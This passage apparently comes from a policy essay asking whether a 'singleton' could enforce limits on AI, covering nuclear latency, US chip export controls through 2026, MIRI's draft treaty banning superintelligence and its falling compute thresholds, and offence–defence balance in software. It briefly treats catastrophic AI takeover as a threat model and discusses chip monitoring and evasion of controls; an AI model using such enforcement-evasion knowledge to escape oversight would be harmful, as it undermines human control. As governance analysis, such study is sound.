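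Several countries are far richer than Iran, have advanced nuclear industries and have never built a bomb. Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium for power stations around the world. Japan has its own enrichment plant and about 45 tonnes of plutonium extracted from spent fuel. Most is in Britain and France, but the 8 or 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. No foreign power has had to cap Japan's economy to keep it from building them.

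Japan has not built a bomb even though its breakout time is short, so its case does not show that long breakout times are what stops rich countries. Japan's restraint depends on IAEA inspections of its plants, opposition to nuclear weapons among much of the public since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the United States' promise to defend it. Building a bomb would put that alliance at risk.

South Korea shows how much an alliance with the United States can matter. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States made it stop by threatening the whole relationship, including its security commitments. South Korea has since become one of the world's richest industrial countries without building a bomb, but about 70 percent of its people now say in polls that they want one. If they stopped trusting American protection,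 their government could probably build a weapon within a few years.

Iran keeps this latent capability under any threshold. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran already had the technical ability to build a bomb but had not decided to do so. Limits on uranium can lengthen the time Iran would need to build one, but they can't remove its engineers' knowledge. The Arms Control Association therefore recommended that the United States also address Iran's reasons for wanting a weapon, by engaging it on regional security and supporting its economic development. The association warned in 2020 that military strikes would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran that it needed a bomb to deter another attack.

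American protection reassures Japan and South Korea, but Iran mainly fears the states that enforce the limits, and no ally has been able to protect it from them. A subject that feared the singleton would be in the same position. That subject could also point to Iraq, which gave up its weapons and was invaded, and to Libya, whose ruler gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown eight years later by rebels with NATO air support. To rely on thresholds, a singleton would have to convince its subjects that they would be safe if they complied.

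## American controls on AI chips for China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. These chips are much more widely useful than the material covered by the limits on Iran, a material that most industries never use.

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said it had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies.

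A leader can stay a couple of chip generations ahead of its rival without stopping the rival's growth. Suppose a new generation of chips comes out every two years, twice as fast as the last, and the leader sells its rival only chips that are two generations old. The leader's chips are then four times as fast as the rival's. Ten years later both sides' chips are 32 times faster than they were, and the leader's are still four times as fast as the rival's. If the leader instead freezes its rival's chips at today's speed, its own chips will be 128 times as fast as the rival's after ten years. A leader that wants the largest possible lead would keep adding restrictions until more of them would do it too much harm or there was nothing left to restrict.

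Sullivan applied this aim to a few technologies, though his phrase "such as" left the list open, and he didn't propose holding down Chinese incomes. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) argued that the new aim in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

### Chips, tools and people in October 2022

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and would refuse most applications by default.

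A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for speed. The score, which later rules call total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. For logic chips, the limit was roughly the 14-nanometre generation, which the leading factories had reached in about 2014. From the start, Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make such chips.

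The Bureau gave military reasons, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. It had previously restricted particular buyers and uses, but it argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which products would end up with the army. Even a government that only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese army would have to keep them from Chinese internet companies too if nobody could check who used them. A singleton that could inspect Chinese data centres might not need to restrict those companies.

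The fixed score had more to do with Sullivan's aim. It was just below the score of the A100, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had released in 2020. Because the limit didn't rise as American chips improved, the gap between what American and Chinese companies could buy widened without any further decision.

| Nvidia chip | On sale from | TPP (rounded) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
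| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 (an H100 with slower links) | 2023 | 15,800 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,370 | free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | possible case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | restricted |

### Repairs in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon got around the limit with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so it needed no licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that brought it close to the frontier at the end of 2024.

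The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test of how fast chips exchange data. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it packed its computing power into a small area. The lower threshold stopped buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. Sellers also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limit, while chips for consumer products were exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

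The 2023 rule also required sellers to get a licence to export chips to about forty more countries, because chips sold there might be passed on to China. The Bureau would normally approve these sales, but by default it would refuse any buyer whose parent company was Chinese, wherever the buyer was.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, made most of it. China could manufacture some processors, but they were of little use for large models without this memory. A further rule in January 2025 required chip factories to check their customers more carefully, after parts made by TSMC in Taiwan turned up in processors from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

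Even a government with a much more modest aim would have had to close most of these loopholes. A limit on fast chips achieves little if the buyer can get the same chip with slower links, order it through a subsidiary in Dubai or build it from imported parts. The limits on Iran's centrifuges extended to rotors and bellows for the same reason.

### Quotas for countries that were not rivals

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have made advanced AI chips subject to licensing worldwide. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

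Eighteen close allies could still buy chips almost freely, and China remained shut out. Most other countries got a national quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although companies that met strict security conditions could exceed it. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for unpublished models whose training took 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Without this restriction, a company could have trained a model where chips were plentiful and then sent it to a country that couldn't buy the chips.

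The national quotas are the closest the United States has come to a growth cap. They would have limited a country's compute regardless of its intended use, and they applied to India, Poland and Switzerland, none of which threatened American supremacy. Inspections and reporting might have been enough to stop chips from reaching China. The quotas would also have kept most of the largest AI data centres in the United States and a few allied countries, a separate goal that the administration chose.

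The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The controls on China continued without the quotas, so the quotas can't have been essential to them. But the rule would also have restricted the supply of chips to data centres in Southeast Asia, which Chinese companies kept renting for another eighteen months.

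### Sales permitted and refused

The Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on direct sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits, but the chip's fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its own companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

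In December Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China if the American government got a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms the following month. The Bureau would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller could ship to China at most half as many of each chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and had to show that these exports would not delay any American order. An American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to keep unauthorised users from reaching them remotely.

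This was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. The H200 was a generation behind the B200, and China could buy more H200s whenever Americans bought more. The Bureau justified the sales by the need to maintain American technological superiority, the same aim that had justified refusing them. That aim seems to have done little to determine the policy, and the government's share of the revenue suggests that money mattered too.

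In September 2025 the Bureau extended its controls again, applying its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, because a blacklisted company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. Within weeks the rule became part of a trade truce between the United States and China. China eased its controls on rare earth minerals, and the Bureau suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The United States could tolerate this gap for a year, but it couldn't easily do without the minerals. A singleton that depended on a rival for materials would have similar trouble enforcing its limits.

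### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent access to them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. One supplier, Megaspeed, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

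The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. (Some accounts give 16 November, the day the Bureau filed it.)

Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it applies to the combined total of linked data centres. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. The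 rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories such as TSMC's.

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a data centre just under the limit could repeat it in about five months. If algorithms have since become 2.8 times more efficient each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the same data centre could now train an equally good model in about three weeks. The limit therefore mainly restricts work at the frontier, and the Bureau would have to keep lowering it to keep Chinese customers at a given level of capability.

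Extending the controls to rented chips was hard to avoid. A chip matters militarily because of how it is used, and the government can infer less and less from a chip's location about who is using it. Even a ban that applied only to the Chinese army would fail if the army could rent chips.

The rule's timing had more to do with politics. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang disputes the suspicion and has since returned to the job. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been working on a rule for months. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that they might show it to the industry as early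 as September. The Bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted it to the end.

Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. To close this gap, the government would have to regulate who may use computers on American soil, which export controls were never meant to do.

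### What the controls have achieved

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15 percent. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and it could easily have missed hidden ones. Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad would count towards other countries' shares.

Smuggling makes China's real share larger. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At one and a half to two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Their estimate depends partly on private data. The public part compares the trade statistics of Taiwan, China and the countries in between. Those statistics also include ordinary servers, so the true number could be quite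 different.

America's lead in models looks smaller than its lead in chips. Epoch AI and the American government measured a lag of only seven or eight months between Chinese and American models. A fivefold advantage in compute should be worth about a year, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. The lag may be shorter partly because Chinese companies copy American models. Nobody knows how small it would be without the controls.

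American companies have lost a lot of business. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Sales recovered somewhat after the US government licensed the H200, and Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia then stopped these shipments and expects no such sales in the current quarter, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

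Chinese chipmakers have grown fast from a small base. Cambricon, one of the largest after Huawei, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. But in June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were as fast as its best model, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, fewer than xAI alone was running in Memphis that summer. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above the official's maximum.

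### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from people who dislike them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. In the Global Times article, technology analyst Chen Jing says the chips Chinese companies already have could sustain current operations for another six to twelve months. Training the next generation of leading models would be much harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months and Chinese companies would have to adapt their software to new hardware.

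Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. After the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Chinese developers who rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's. Huang used a similar argument when he lobbied Trump to permit more sales. Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running finished models. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, although the prototype had not yet made a working chip.

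The controls have probably sped up China's push for self-reliance in chips, but they didn't start it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Sullivan's speech, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it. China would probably have pursued self-reliance under a looser policy too, with less urgency and more American chips in the meantime.

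The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to stop China's development in the name of national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, saying it undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told the Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. Both are interested parties, but the changes of 2025 and 2026 support Huo's description. A Chinese company that expects another reversal has good reason to buy from Huawei even while Nvidia is allowed to sell.

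If the next few years of AI development are decisive, delaying China now could be worthwhile even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. A singleton, however, would need to keep its lead indefinitely. Almost all US measures so far withhold technology that the United States or its allies supply, so US influence shrinks as China replaces that technology with its own. Once China has done so, the United States would have to stop Chinese factories from making Chinese chips to keep the largest possible lead.

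## A proposed treaty against superintelligence and its falling computing limits

Unlike American export controls, a treaty could limit AI development wherever the chips came from, and it would bind the United States too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed one so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. Yudkowsky once hoped that a friendly superintelligence would run the Solar System, but he now argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty would prohibit superintelligence until researchers had learned to make it safe, which could take decades.

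Like a minimal singleton, the coalition in the draft would have to prevent one thing everywhere, even in countries that had not signed, and otherwise leave people alone. It would not be an actual singleton, because the United States and China would each have a veto. The draft allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, pre-emptive action in self-defence. Scher and colleagues don't rely on defences, because they expect at least one new technology to be too hard to defend against.

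### What the draft would restrict

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. The draft therefore limits compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips as fast as Nvidia's H100.

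| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | free |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | only at monitored sites |

The chip limit supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists would spend. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models, but a forbidden training run would be very slow.

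Within 120 days, each member would have to find its larger clusters, register them and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the monitored sites, which is feasible because few companies make the chips. At the sites, inspectors would check that the owners were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

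The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training it across many small sites, and on improving AI chips or their manufacture. A technical body would decide which research had to stop and which could continue under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

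Most of the rules on chips and training work as capability thresholds. Owners could keep their chips and buy more, and people could still use the models they already had. But one clause comes close to a growth cap, because it lets the United States and China limit the world's yearly production of AI chips.

That clause exists because of breakout time. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a country with 100,000 H100s that expelled its inspectors could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided the chips were too useful.

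### Where other proposals draw the line

Other proposals permit much larger training runs, according to a comparison in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training above 10^25 operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would ban training above 10^27 operations and require a licence above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* would also ban clusters that can perform more than 10^19 operations a second, about the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips.

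MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would cover many existing models. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3×10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, a ban at 10^27 would have permitted all of them. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit, which may cover harmless models, partly as a buffer, because each year developers can do more with 10^24 operations.

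### Why the line has to fall

Better algorithms and better training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a limit that starts at L must fall to

L / g^t

after t years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. A limit of 10,000 chips then has to fall to 1,111 after two years, 123 after four and 14 after six. A limit of 16 chips falls below a single chip in about two and a half years. The ban on training would move from 10^24 operations to 10^22, the level below which the draft now leaves everyone alone, in a little over four years.

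A large safety margin doesn't last long. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a model becomes dangerous only if its training takes 10^27 operations. A ban on training above 10^24 operations then starts with a thousandfold margin, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that margin is gone in about six years. Large head starts in wealth also don't last long.

The draft would let the head of its technical body immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues mention that the chip limit might have to come down from 16 to 8. At a threefold annual rate, that cut would offset less than eight months of progress.

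### How fast it falls

The factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Several 2026 publications still use figures close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six. *From AGI to ASI* uses three as a cautious figure and cites another estimate of about six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes estimates equivalent to 2.5 to 3.2 for image recognition, language models and the cost of running models.

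Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, estimated 20 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), with a range of 2 to 200. How long any limit lasts depends heavily on which estimate is right.

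| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10,000 chips must fall to 14 after | 16 chips must fall to 1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 3-fold | 6.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 3.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |

A treaty has to account for how quickly others can repeat an existing result with less compute. Scher measured this directly. For each of a series of test scores, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculated how fast the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold.

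The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but still thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold, though it also calls the method quite unreliable.

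However, a treaty might slow the fall in computing limits. Some recent progress comes from distillation, and if nobody could train larger models, there would eventually be nothing new to copy.

Much of the measured progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If better designs help most in large training runs, a cap on the size of training runs also limits how much those designs help.

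The experiments behind this finding were tiny, using at most 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that capabilities might stagnate if training compute stopped growing, but adds that a lasting limit could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A rate of threefold a year therefore seems low for the past few years but could be about right, or too high, under a treaty that worked.

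### Consumer computers and the case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers and say doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

This could happen fairly soon. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's processing speed, though much less memory. Considering speed alone, at threefold annual progress a limit of 16 H100s would shrink to one such card in about three and a half years. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, says that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

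Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limit from falling low enough to cover people's home computers. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and then the thresholds might not work at all.

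Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a strict limit on compute might slow research by itself. To look for evidence of this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the original papers to estimate how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which is half the number the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

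The transformer's inventors, for example, used a single machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their experiments took about 4×10^19 operations, or 1/250 of the amount at which the draft requires approval. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

Barnett's study counted only published experiments, so it missed failed ones and much of the later work to check that an idea held up in larger models. It also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and every technique for improving a model after its initial training. Because of these gaps, the study probably underestimates how much compute innovation took. But the researchers who ran the experiments had no particular reason to save compute, and might have managed with less if they had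 needed to.

The compute needed for a typical innovation was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would prevent many more innovations. But Barnett thinks scarcity could push researchers towards ideas that are easier to test with little compute. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

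### Finding clusters that nobody has declared

A falling limit also makes enforcement harder, some parts more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: supervising the chips at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared facilities. They conclude that finding undeclared facilities becomes infeasible first as the limit falls. Inspectors face the same problem in Iran, where they have to detect secret enrichment plants. The other two tasks stay feasible longer because they involve chips that inspectors already know about or can follow from the factory.

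Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at what is technically possible. They left out law, politics and commercial interests, any of which might stop enforcement earlier. They also didn't ask how well a research ban could slow the threshold's fall.

A singleton that only lowered its computing limits would therefore start by supervising a small number of large data centres and end by searching any building for a few chips. Enforcement would affect far more people, even though the prohibition would be just as narrow.

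### Holding the line still

One reply is that the singleton could stop the research, so the computing limit would no longer have to fall. It might need to watch only a small number of people closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier progress. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. US law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

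The wider circle, though, includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, around a million who work for the main chip companies, and millions more who know the basics of AI. Barnett's study of innovations suggests that an important idea can come from a small group with modest equipment. To prevent every such idea, a singleton would have to control what people taught and published about much of computer science.

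The ban would also have to be very effective. Even if it reduced progress from threefold a year to 10 percent a year, a limit of 10,000 chips would fall to 14 in about 69 years, and a limit of 16 would fall to one in 29 years. That might be slow enough for a treaty meant to last decades, but not for a singleton, which has to stay supreme permanently.

Progress can't go on forever, since acquiring any ability must take some minimum amount of computing. But that minimum might be below the draft's limit. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. Over 30 years, this comes to about 10^24 operations, the level of the draft's ban. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that training an AI to a human level of ability might not require a forbidden amount of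 computing.

The singleton would also have to decide whether the ban applied to itself. The MIRI draft binds the United States and China along with everyone else, and Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. A singleton that stopped its own research would resemble Goertzel's AI Nanny, whose own intelligence stays roughly fixed. If it continued in secret, it would keep discovering ways to build the forbidden systems with less computing power, and a single leak could make its limits obsolete.

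AI systems that do research make the ban even harder to enforce. Barnett's *The Closing Window* points out that interviewing scientists is of little use if a model can do their work. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Governments would then have to supervise how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. They could order the developer to delete the model, but nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

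Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before models could contribute much to building superintelligence. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do so. A year later, Barnett warned that AI companies were racing to automate AI research. If the companies succeed before governments sign a treaty, the treaty will have to require supervision of how existing models are used, which Scher and colleagues mostly hoped to avoid in their 2025 draft.

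### Better detection

Another reply is that inspectors may get better at finding small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the difficulty of finding them comes from present methods or is more fundamental. If detection improved as fast as the limit fell, the singleton could leave research and publication unrestricted.

How intrusive this would be depends on the method. Scher and colleagues discuss chips with built-in mechanisms that would let inspectors monitor them remotely, and cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to make the mechanisms secure enough. Owners could then keep such chips anywhere, without inspectors on site. This would be less intrusive than the draft's present rules, which require larger clusters to be at declared sites with inspectors present.

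It would work less well for the millions of chips already in use, which lack the mechanisms. If the limit fell to the level of a gaming card, every new computer of that speed would need such a mechanism. The singleton would forbid very little, much like Yudkowsky's sysop, but to enforce the rule it would need access to almost every computer. Whether people would call that minimal probably depends on how much the mechanism revealed. A chip that reported only that its owner was training a large model would be easier to accept than one that reported everything the owner did.

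### Whether other wealth stays free

Limits on compute would still leave most kinds of wealth unrestricted. The draft treaty doesn't cap anyone's income, and farms, hospitals and car factories could expand freely. It is much narrower than the embargo on Iraq. If a singleton had to control only AI chips, its subjects could become many times richer without breaking any rules.

However, restricting research into better ways of making AI chips could also slow progress in ordinary computers, because some of the same processes make chips for phones. If Davidson is right that AGI would make economies grow much faster, a ban on building it would prevent much of that growth, as in Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario.

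A general cap on wealth would be a poor substitute for these controls. At threefold annual progress, one H100 chip could do in two and a half years what takes 16 today. An H100 costs about $31,000 at 2025 prices, roughly the price of a car. A singleton could not make that unaffordable without making almost everyone poor. It would gain much more from controlling what people knew about AI or what they did with their computers.

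## Software security and whether defence can replace limits on growth

A singleton needs to keep lowering its limits on computing only if a rival that evades them can do serious damage. If defending something took far fewer resources than attacking it, the singleton could let others buy as many chips as they liked. Software security is a good test of this argument because AI has recently made both attackers and defenders much stronger.

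### How the balance changes as both sides grow

In the study of war, the offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that when attack is easier, states have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first. Later writers often express the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

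*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for a successful attack often changes as spending grows. If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, it won't necessarily take $6 million to overcome a $2 million one. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because invaders go round the wall. With twice the money it can close the whole border, which makes it far more than twice as hard to invade. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army went round it in 1940.

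Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. A program contains some number N of flaws that an intruder could use. The attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. With attacker effort A and defender effort D, the attacker can expect to end up with

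min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds five. The defender knows half of all the flaws, so on average it knows half of the attacker's five, and the attacker keeps 2.5. The table gives the result for other levels of effort. Its last column changes the model by supposing that the defender manages to fix only half of what it finds.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker keeps if the defender fixes all it finds | If the defender fixes half |
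|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws, but it later helps the defender, because the flaws run out. A defending singleton that had found and fixed all ten flaws could ignore its rivals' wealth, at least as far as software was concerned.

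In the last column, where the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker gains every time both sides search harder. In this version of the model, extra effort on both sides can eventually help the defender only if it fixes more than half. The original model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers and AI systems add all the time as they write code. On the other hand, if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that this would favour the defender.

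Some kinds of defence may never reach the turning point. Suppose an interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying a missile, and the defender fires two at each one. A quarter get through, so 25 hit if the attacker launches 100, and 250 if both sides have ten times as many weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the air with enough interceptors to stop everything, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Where defence works like this, a singleton that only kept a constant lead would suffer more damage as everyone grew, and might eventually suffer more than it could survive.

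### Finding flaws and fixing them

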